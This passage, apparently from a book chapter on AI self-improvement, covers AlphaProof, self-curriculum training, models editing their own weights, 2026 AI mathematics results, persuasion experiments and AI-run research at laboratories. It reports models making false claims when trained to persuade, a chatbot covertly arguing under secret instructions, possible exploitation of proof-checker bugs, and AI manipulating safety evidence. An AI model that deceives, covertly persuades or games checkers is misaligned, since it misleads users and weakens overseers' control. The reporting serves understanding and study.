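*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns from whether Lean accepts its proofs. Its developers needed many problems, and writing them in Lean by hand is slow. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), they used a version of the company's Gemini model to translate about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions. Translating each problem several times gave AlphaProof about 80 million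 formal statements to practise on. Mistranslations did little harm, because a garbled Olympiad problem is still a definite statement that the system can learn from proving or disproving.

AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time. Its neural network proposes a step, Lean applies the step and returns what remains to be proved, and a search program follows the more promising branches. When nothing remains to be proved on a branch, the network is trained on the finished proof, which makes it more likely to propose similar steps in later searches.

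Some problems are so hard that every search fails, so, as with GRPO, there is no success to learn from. For these problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning. It generates many variants of the problem, some of them easier, and trains only on those variants and the original. Solving the easier variants provides a training signal that the original could not, and the system works towards solving the original.

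At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) reports that people first translated the problems into Lean and that some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get. Later systems were much less limited in these ways. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a Lean system called Aristotle that performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad and two others that solved all twelve problems on that year's Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates.

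### Models that set their own problems

AlphaProof's variants start from a problem that somebody else chose. Two projects in 2025 gave the whole job of setting problems to a model.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model in two roles. As proposer, it writes short Python programs with inputs, and the Python interpreter runs them to get the outputs. As solver, it tries to work out a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. No human writes the questions or answers. If the solver succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, or zero if the solver never succeeds. The proposer is therefore rewarded most for problems that the solver solves only occasionally.

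After practicing only on code, a 7-billion-weight coding model gained 15.2 points on average across several mathematics benchmarks and 5.0 on coding benchmarks. Larger models gained more. The combined average rose 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a model and ordinary mathematics questions. One copy, the Challenger, writes questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each of them several times. There is no interpreter to settle who is right, so the system takes the Solver's most common answer as correct. The Challenger's reward is

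1 − 2|*p* − ½|

where *p* is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. The reward peaks when the Solver is split evenly, which is also where the GRPO table shows the largest total adjustment.

Over three rounds, a 4-billion-weight model improved from about 42.6 to 49.1 on average across mathematics benchmarks. As the questions got harder, the majority answers used to train the Solver became less reliable, falling from about 79% correct in the first round to 63% in the third. With further rounds, benchmark accuracy stopped rising and then fell, sooner in the smaller models.

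*Absolute Zero* doesn't have this limit, because an interpreter returns the right output for difficult programs as reliably as for easy ones. This difference between the two projects seems to me more important than the shape of their rewards. A model can write its own curriculum for quite a long time if something outside it supplies the correct answers, but if it uses its own votes as the answer key, it eventually starts learning its own mistakes.

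Neither reward depends on whether a problem is worth solving. A proposer can earn the full reward for a long, dull calculation in which the solver often makes mistakes, and there are many such calculations.

### Models that change their own weights

In all of these projects, people wrote the program that uses rewards to update the model's weights. Two other lines of research give the model part of that job.

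*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes its own study notes, such as a list of things the passage implies. A short training run on those notes updates the model's weights, and the model then answers questions about the passage without access to the text. An outer round of training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of notes that lead to better answers.

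Training directly on the passage raised the share of correct answers only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after two outer rounds, slightly better than notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is interesting because the model had become better at producing its own updates. This resembles the result of a swap test, though the model receiving the updates had changed too. The gains did not accumulate well, because the model increasingly forgot earlier passages as it absorbed new ones.

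In SEAL, an ordinary optimizer still computes the changes to the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the optimizer and had the model edit its weights directly, which they call self-rewriting. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session in which it could read and overwrite its own weights. The model could run itself up to twenty times in a session, but the software blocked any form of training.

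In the best session, the model increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edit let the model finish more of the answers it could already find, but probably didn't teach it more mathematics. Its main failing was that it kept writing when it should have stopped. In one case it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. In a diagnostic test with a short token limit, 80.5% of its answers were cut off, while 96% of those it finished were correct.

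The eight sessions are also weaker evidence of continuing improvement than their rising graph suggests. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted it in the other three, and each submitted edit scored higher than the last. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on another. Three unrelated edits of different quality would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. In the earlier notation, *X* changed and *I* stayed the same.

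Model size made a large difference. The 2-billion-weight model in the same family made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had reduced its score to zero, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that took its score from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues also gave the largest model a copy of itself in which very strong noise replaced eight rows of one matrix. The model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 healthy ones. Together, these edits raised the copy's score from 0% to 33%. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have raised it to 55%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%.

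### What these models have proved

Small open models are useful for showing how each method works, but the strongest mathematical results of 2026 come from far larger models inside the laboratories, which keep their training recipes mostly secret.

On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time. It can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

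OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how much steering this took. Staff heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved and set agents to work on all the open ones. They assigned separate groups of agents to the two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that would prove smoothness and the two that would disprove it. After about a hundred agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to work from. They later used Codex, a coding tool, to share each group's best ideas with the others, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

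The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It produced the proof about 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Credit for the result is in dispute, because Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related questions. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. In November the two announced a stronger result of their own, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous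 problem*).

OpenAI's next major result concerned the multiplication of matrices, or tables of numbers, which takes up most of the computation in AI. The textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices needs about *n*³ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later work lowered it to 2.371. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, whereas many researchers had expected 2. For very large matrices, doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 8 for the textbook method. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that OpenAI proved the faster method in October and proved in November that no method can beat it, and that several outside researchers have since found their own proofs of the October result. The exponent describes growth at enormous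 sizes, so the result is unlikely to make AI training cheaper.

Then, on November 20, Alpöge, a professional mathematician, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Anthropic's Claude had found together. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. According to the account summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

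People contributed least to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI says that its model generated the mathematical arguments, and that staff helped prepare the manuscripts, helped formalise the proofs, and take responsibility for their correctness.

In these results, AI systems went further than mathematicians had in decades or, for the Riemann hypothesis, in 167 years. The results are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because people picked the target in each case, and the better model that became available partway through the Navier–Stokes work came from an OpenAI training run that the agents were not directing.

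### Choosing the problem and the checker

Developers direct mathematical ability mainly by deciding which problems a system works on and what counts as a solution. The choice of problem can depend on company strategy. Pachocki has said that OpenAI could push its mathematics research further but puts recursive self-improvement (RSI) first.

Choosing a problem for a model doesn't determine what it will produce. Some months before Alpöge's proof, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Mathematicians had wanted that result for years, but nobody had asked the model for it.

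Checking offers firmer control, but a checker can only confirm the statement it is given, and Lean's conventions make it easy to write the wrong one. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0, so "3 − 5 + 5 = 5" is a theorem. The kernel would correctly accept it, but a person who had ordinary subtraction in mind would have learned something false. Such errors do little harm in training, where a system works through millions of machine-translated statements, but they matter a great deal when someone wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true.

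The matrix result shows a mild version of the gap. Maier points out that OpenAI's written theorem covers methods that use division, whereas the Lean statement allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems, so the difference matters little here. But a reader has to compare the two statements to notice the difference, and has to know Strassen's theorem to see that it matters little.

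Specialists closed this gap carefully for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that people had to check only a few lines of definitions, and software could check the rest. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the library, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. One checker took about 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

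That arrangement depends on the checkers being sound. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a series of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but still built con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The concern is more serious in training than in a single proof attempt, because if a bug let even a few false proofs through, reinforcement learning would reward whatever produced them.

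Even a perfect checker does not test for much of what mathematicians want from a proof. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal. They also argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

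Alpöge's proof, two months later, was nearly a caricature of what they had in mind. We know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but we still have very little idea why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that an attempt to make the proof readable passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called the outcome an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Mathematicians can come to understand a result after it has been proved. Within weeks of OpenAI's October result on matrix multiplication, Shpilka (2026) had written an *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* for other researchers, but a person had to decide that the exposition was worth writing. To train a model to explain its proofs well, a developer would need a reward for good explanation, which no proof checker can compute.

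## Training models to out-persuade people

Persuasiveness, like the quality of an explanation, can't be checked mechanically. Developers can still train it by asking people what they think before and after a conversation and using the difference as a score.

### Turning opinions into a reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at arguing for public ownership of the railways. A participant rates their agreement with that policy from 0 to 100, chats with the model for a few minutes, and rates it again. If the rating rises from 40 to 52, the conversation scores 12. People answer the same question differently from one occasion to the next, so researchers average the scores of many participants and subtract the average change in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The difference is the persuasive effect, in percentage points.

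Asking people about every possible reply would be too slow, so the developer trains a reward model to predict how much a participant's opinion will change, given the conversation so far and a candidate for the next reply. At each turn, the persuading model drafts a dozen or more replies, and the system sends the one with the highest predicted change. This method doesn't change the persuading model's weights. A developer could go further and use the predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, as AlphaProof's developers used the results of Lean's proof checks.

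Collecting the feedback to train a persuasive model takes a lot of people's time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations. Their persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the training data took roughly 8,400 hours of people's time. AlphaProof was trained on about 80 million formal statements, and the same number of nine-minute conversations would take 12 million hours.

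Measuring persuasion is also slow and noisy. Much of a conversation's effect fades, so a developer who wants lasting changes of opinion has to wait weeks or months to measure them. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid in one run, but a later experiment with about a thousand conversations by human debaters could measure the AI's lead over them only to within 1.5 points. A reward model can score replies quickly, but its scores are predictions, and picking the highest-scoring of a dozen replies favours those whose effect it overestimates.

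### What made models more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK. They tested 19 language models, from one with half a billion weights to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, on 707 political positions balanced between left and right. They instructed each model to argue for a set position using one of eight strategies chosen at random.

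Talking to a model persuaded people more than reading a 200-word message it wrote. The effect of a conversation was 41% larger for GPT-4o and 52% larger for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The experiments varied several factors separately. Most of the table's last column comes from the version of the paper that Hackenburg and colleagues prepared for the journal *Science*.

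| What changed | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| A reward model choosing replies, for open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| A reward model choosing replies, for companies' finished models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.26 (may be chance) | not given |
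| Information about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than people had feared. Among open models given the same training after pretraining, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, the relationship between computing power and persuasion was too weak to distinguish from chance. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a 3.5-point larger effect than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That difference is larger than the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

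The reward model helped weaker models most. It raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could therefore build highly persuasive systems. That warning needs qualifying, because the reward model that chose among the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

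Tailoring arguments to the individual, the method that has worried people most, never added more than a point. Two strategies from research on human persuasion, reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Providing information worked better. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most effective choices would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, about four times the average.

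### The fall in accuracy

More of those claims would also be wrong. In the combined system, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The reward model had learned only to predict changes in opinion. Using it on the open models raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The instruction to use high-quality facts lowered accuracy more. Under that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

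The training made the models more persuasive, as the researchers intended, but it also made them say more false things. A developer who looked only at the opinion scores would have missed this. Participants wouldn't have reported it either, because in later experiments people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

But the false claims don't seem to be why the models persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models apparently make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims. This is fairly good news for control, since a developer who thinks to measure inaccuracy might be able to penalise it without losing much of the persuasive effect. Training on successful conversations made models hardly more persuasive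 but 4.9 points more accurate, which was also an unintended side effect.

The change between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret. The newer one was more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has kept the details of that training private, and nothing suggests the training was aimed at persuasion. If it wasn't, the increase in persuasiveness was a side effect too, and it was larger than the increase Hackenburg and colleagues got by training for persuasion.

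### Against debaters and fundraisers

By 2026, commercial models no longer needed special training to out-persuade skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructing them to argue from information. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

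In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 crowd workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
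| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward, they were about one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated individual effects for 275 people in the first two experiments, and none scored above the AI's average.

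The AI won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the same length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did as well as the coached debaters. This is evidence against the AI having an unusual gift for rhetoric, but people who argue with these systems outside the experiment will face them without those limits. The setting also suited the AI. People could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and everyone was talking to a stranger in writing. A doctor or friend, or a salesperson talking in person, might do better.

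In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, just over three times as much. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than setting up a monthly payment, but it is still a real decision about money rather than a survey rating.

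Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these studies are paid for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. They gave people four weeks of normal use to get used to the chatbot and trust it, then randomly switched some of them to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against the user's view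 of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could bring the subject up without arousing suspicion. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which it argued about basic income openly.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. The covert model had to wait for a suitable opening and keep its argument short enough to pass unnoticed, so it could not make dozens of claims, which is how these systems persuade. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model was worse at covert persuasion, sentence for sentence. The limit seems to be how much argument people will sit through. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that an AI company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that regulators could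 more easily restrict open persuasion and customers would be more likely to resent it. Their experiment covers only one issue, picked because opinions on it should be relatively easy to move. Even the small shift from covert persuasion could decide a close referendum if a company used it on all its users.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that success in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world, and that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to superhuman persuaders, we should be able to see the results. That's a fair challenge, but a successful covert campaign would be hard to see, and campaigns have reportedly begun using AI for two-way text conversations with voters. We have better evidence about what happens when people listen than about how often they do. Voters mostly don't listen, but the people who must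 approve an AI system's next step read its arguments closely as part of their job.

### Directing and withholding the ability

Developers can direct persuasion quite easily, because a model will usually argue for whichever side it is told to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models, which were allowed to lie, raised belief when they argued for a theory and lowered it when they argued against. People who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against.

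Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. But both safeguards restrict what a model will argue for without making it less able to persuade. The accuracy instruction also works only if the person writing the model's instructions chooses to include it, and it would do little to stop a model from misleading people with true statements, as a good deal of political advocacy already does.

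Training the ability away looks much harder. The models that beat the debaters recalled relevant facts and set them out quickly and clearly, which is also what people want from an assistant explaining a diagnosis or a tax form. A model that could no longer do this would probably be less persuasive, but it would also be less useful. Slowing the models down and shortening their replies removed their advantage over people in the experiment, but doing so also makes models less useful.

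Persuasiveness depends on more than general ability. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. They found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements by differing amounts, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Together with the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, this suggests that developers' training choices strongly affect how persuasive a model is, whether or not they intend it.

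Researchers can withhold the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 experiments, does not allow most of the transcripts to be shared, partly because someone could train a persuasive model on conversations labelled with their effect on opinion. But a company with a popular chatbot already has a vast supply of conversations. It would still need to collect the before-and-after ratings, but it could do that without recruiting strangers.

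### How the companies' safety frameworks treat persuasion

The leading companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Persuasion has an uncertain place in these documents.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which had a "Critical" level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI no longer includes persuasion among the three kinds of ability it tracks. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

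The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons for the change unconvincing. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) defended it, arguing in part that persuasion is hard to test before a model's release. Such testing is slow, but a few thousand participants were enough to show AI's clear lead over champion debaters, and a company that spends heavily on training could afford a test of that size.

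OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers, but this is the only one for which OpenAI sets no graded levels of ability. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

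Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version dated April 17) is the only one of the three companies' frameworks with a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Reaching the threshold triggers a review of safeguards before the model's release, but Google labels the threshold exploratory and doesn't put a number on "substantially". Google DeepMind (2026) does test manipulation on people, and measures a model's effectiveness at manipulating separately from its tendency to do so.

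Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has no threshold for persuasion, although Anthropic's models were the most persuasive in both 2026 comparisons. The company relies on its usage rules and other research for harms that are not on the policy's list of catastrophic risks. Anthropic also did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced its compliance framework for California in December 2025.

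Part of the difficulty is deciding what to forbid. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. This distinction is sensible for a framework, but hard to apply to a system that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes. Few people could inspect them all, and a model can mislead its listener even if nobody intended it to.

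Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who use its models, so this category doesn't cover a model that manipulates the company's own staff. Anthropic comes closer to covering that case. In its policy, it asks developers for evidence that their models have no tendency to deceive or manipulate users, and warns that when AI has done much of the research behind a safety assessment, it may have manipulated the evidence.

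## AI systems that do AI research, and whether the gains compound

Anthropic's warning about manipulated evidence has practical importance because AI already does a large share of the research at the leading laboratories. Skill at AI research matters more for recursive self-improvement (RSI) than skill at mathematics or persuasion, because a model that gets better at AI research may help to build an even better model.

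### Who does what in the making of a model

In its September 2026 account of its own research, OpenAI divides the work of making a model into six stages. The scheme comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Stage | What it includes | What agents do now |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Very little |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Propose experiments toward a goal that people have set |
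| Build | Code and datasets | Write most of the code |
| Run | Training runs, test runs, hardware | Monitor runs and repair many of the faults |
| Analyse | Making sense of experiments | Suggest what a result means and what to try next |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Answer technical questions and write up their own results |

OpenAI used the scheme to sort the text that its coding agents produced between January and August. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were producing more text in every category, including much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text.

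That last finding is weaker evidence than it seems. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and a training script takes thousands of lines, so planning would make up little of the text even if agents did all of the planning. OpenAI's explicit statement that people still make the decisions is better evidence.

Anthropic describes a similar division of labor, in which an engineer set the problem and Claude worked out how to solve it. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and the engineer asked Claude to find the cause, giving it access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days.

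### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The Anthropic essay that reports this figure elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025.) Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

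Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge guessed that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would never have paid someone to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of work.

Surveying staff doesn't solve the problem. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's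 small sample, coarse questions and framing, and its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

A more controlled test uses a fixed piece of code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The test resembles a swap test in that respect, although the models were improving a small training program and not an AI system like themselves.

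Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment, which is harder. It picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. It showed several models the work up to that moment and asked each for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

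These were moments when the researcher had gone astray, so there was a lot of room to do better. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. We can combine the two figures. If researchers go astray in a share *a* of such moments, the model's suggestion is better in

0.64*a* + 0.20(1 − *a*)

of them, which exceeds one half only when *a* is above 68%. Researchers presumably don't go wrong two times in three, so on these numbers a laboratory that let the model make every choice would do worse. The rise from 51% to 64% is still real evidence of improvement, if we trust one Claude to judge another.

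OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its people worked. The median researcher (ranked by use of agents) now uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

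The 3.1 figure measures running time, not results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight human hours, and notes that it includes the helpers that agents launch themselves. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to the total as one that spends the same time solving a problem. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so the agents did not do all of this work on their own. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown significantly over the same period.

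*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports another figure, which Anthropic announced in September. It is hard to compare with any of OpenAI's figures because it depends so much on what counts as leading. An agent may lead a task from start to finish after a person has decided that the task is worth doing.

### One number for progress toward RSI

OpenAI also measures its models' research skills with a single score, the RSI index. The index uses tasks from real AI research, including debugging research systems, speeding up low-level code and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments, and improving another model. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5.

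To interpret that, we would need to know the weight of each kind of task, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If there were four kinds of task with equal weight, a rise of 16.2 points could mean that the model had improved by 16.2 points on each kind, or by about 65 points on debugging and not at all on the rest. These two cases would have quite different implications for RSI. With other weights, the gap between the same two models' scores could also differ. OpenAI can still use the index to check whether its models are improving at the tasks it chose to count, but outsiders can't use it to judge how close the company is to a system that builds its successor.

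The evaluation company Vals AI publishes a separate index with nearly the same name, the *Vals RSI Index* (2026). It scores models on autonomous research into language models and compares them with published results, people and other leading models. Scores on one index can't be used to predict scores on the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that no model in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a more cautious judgment than a 16-point jump might suggest. According to The Decoder, Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly underspecified prompt. (Post-training is everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.) But Luna is weaker than Sol, so training it falls far short of building a successor.

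### A research project from beginning to end

Each of these measurements covers only part of a research project. Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can do a whole project, from having the idea to showing that it works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

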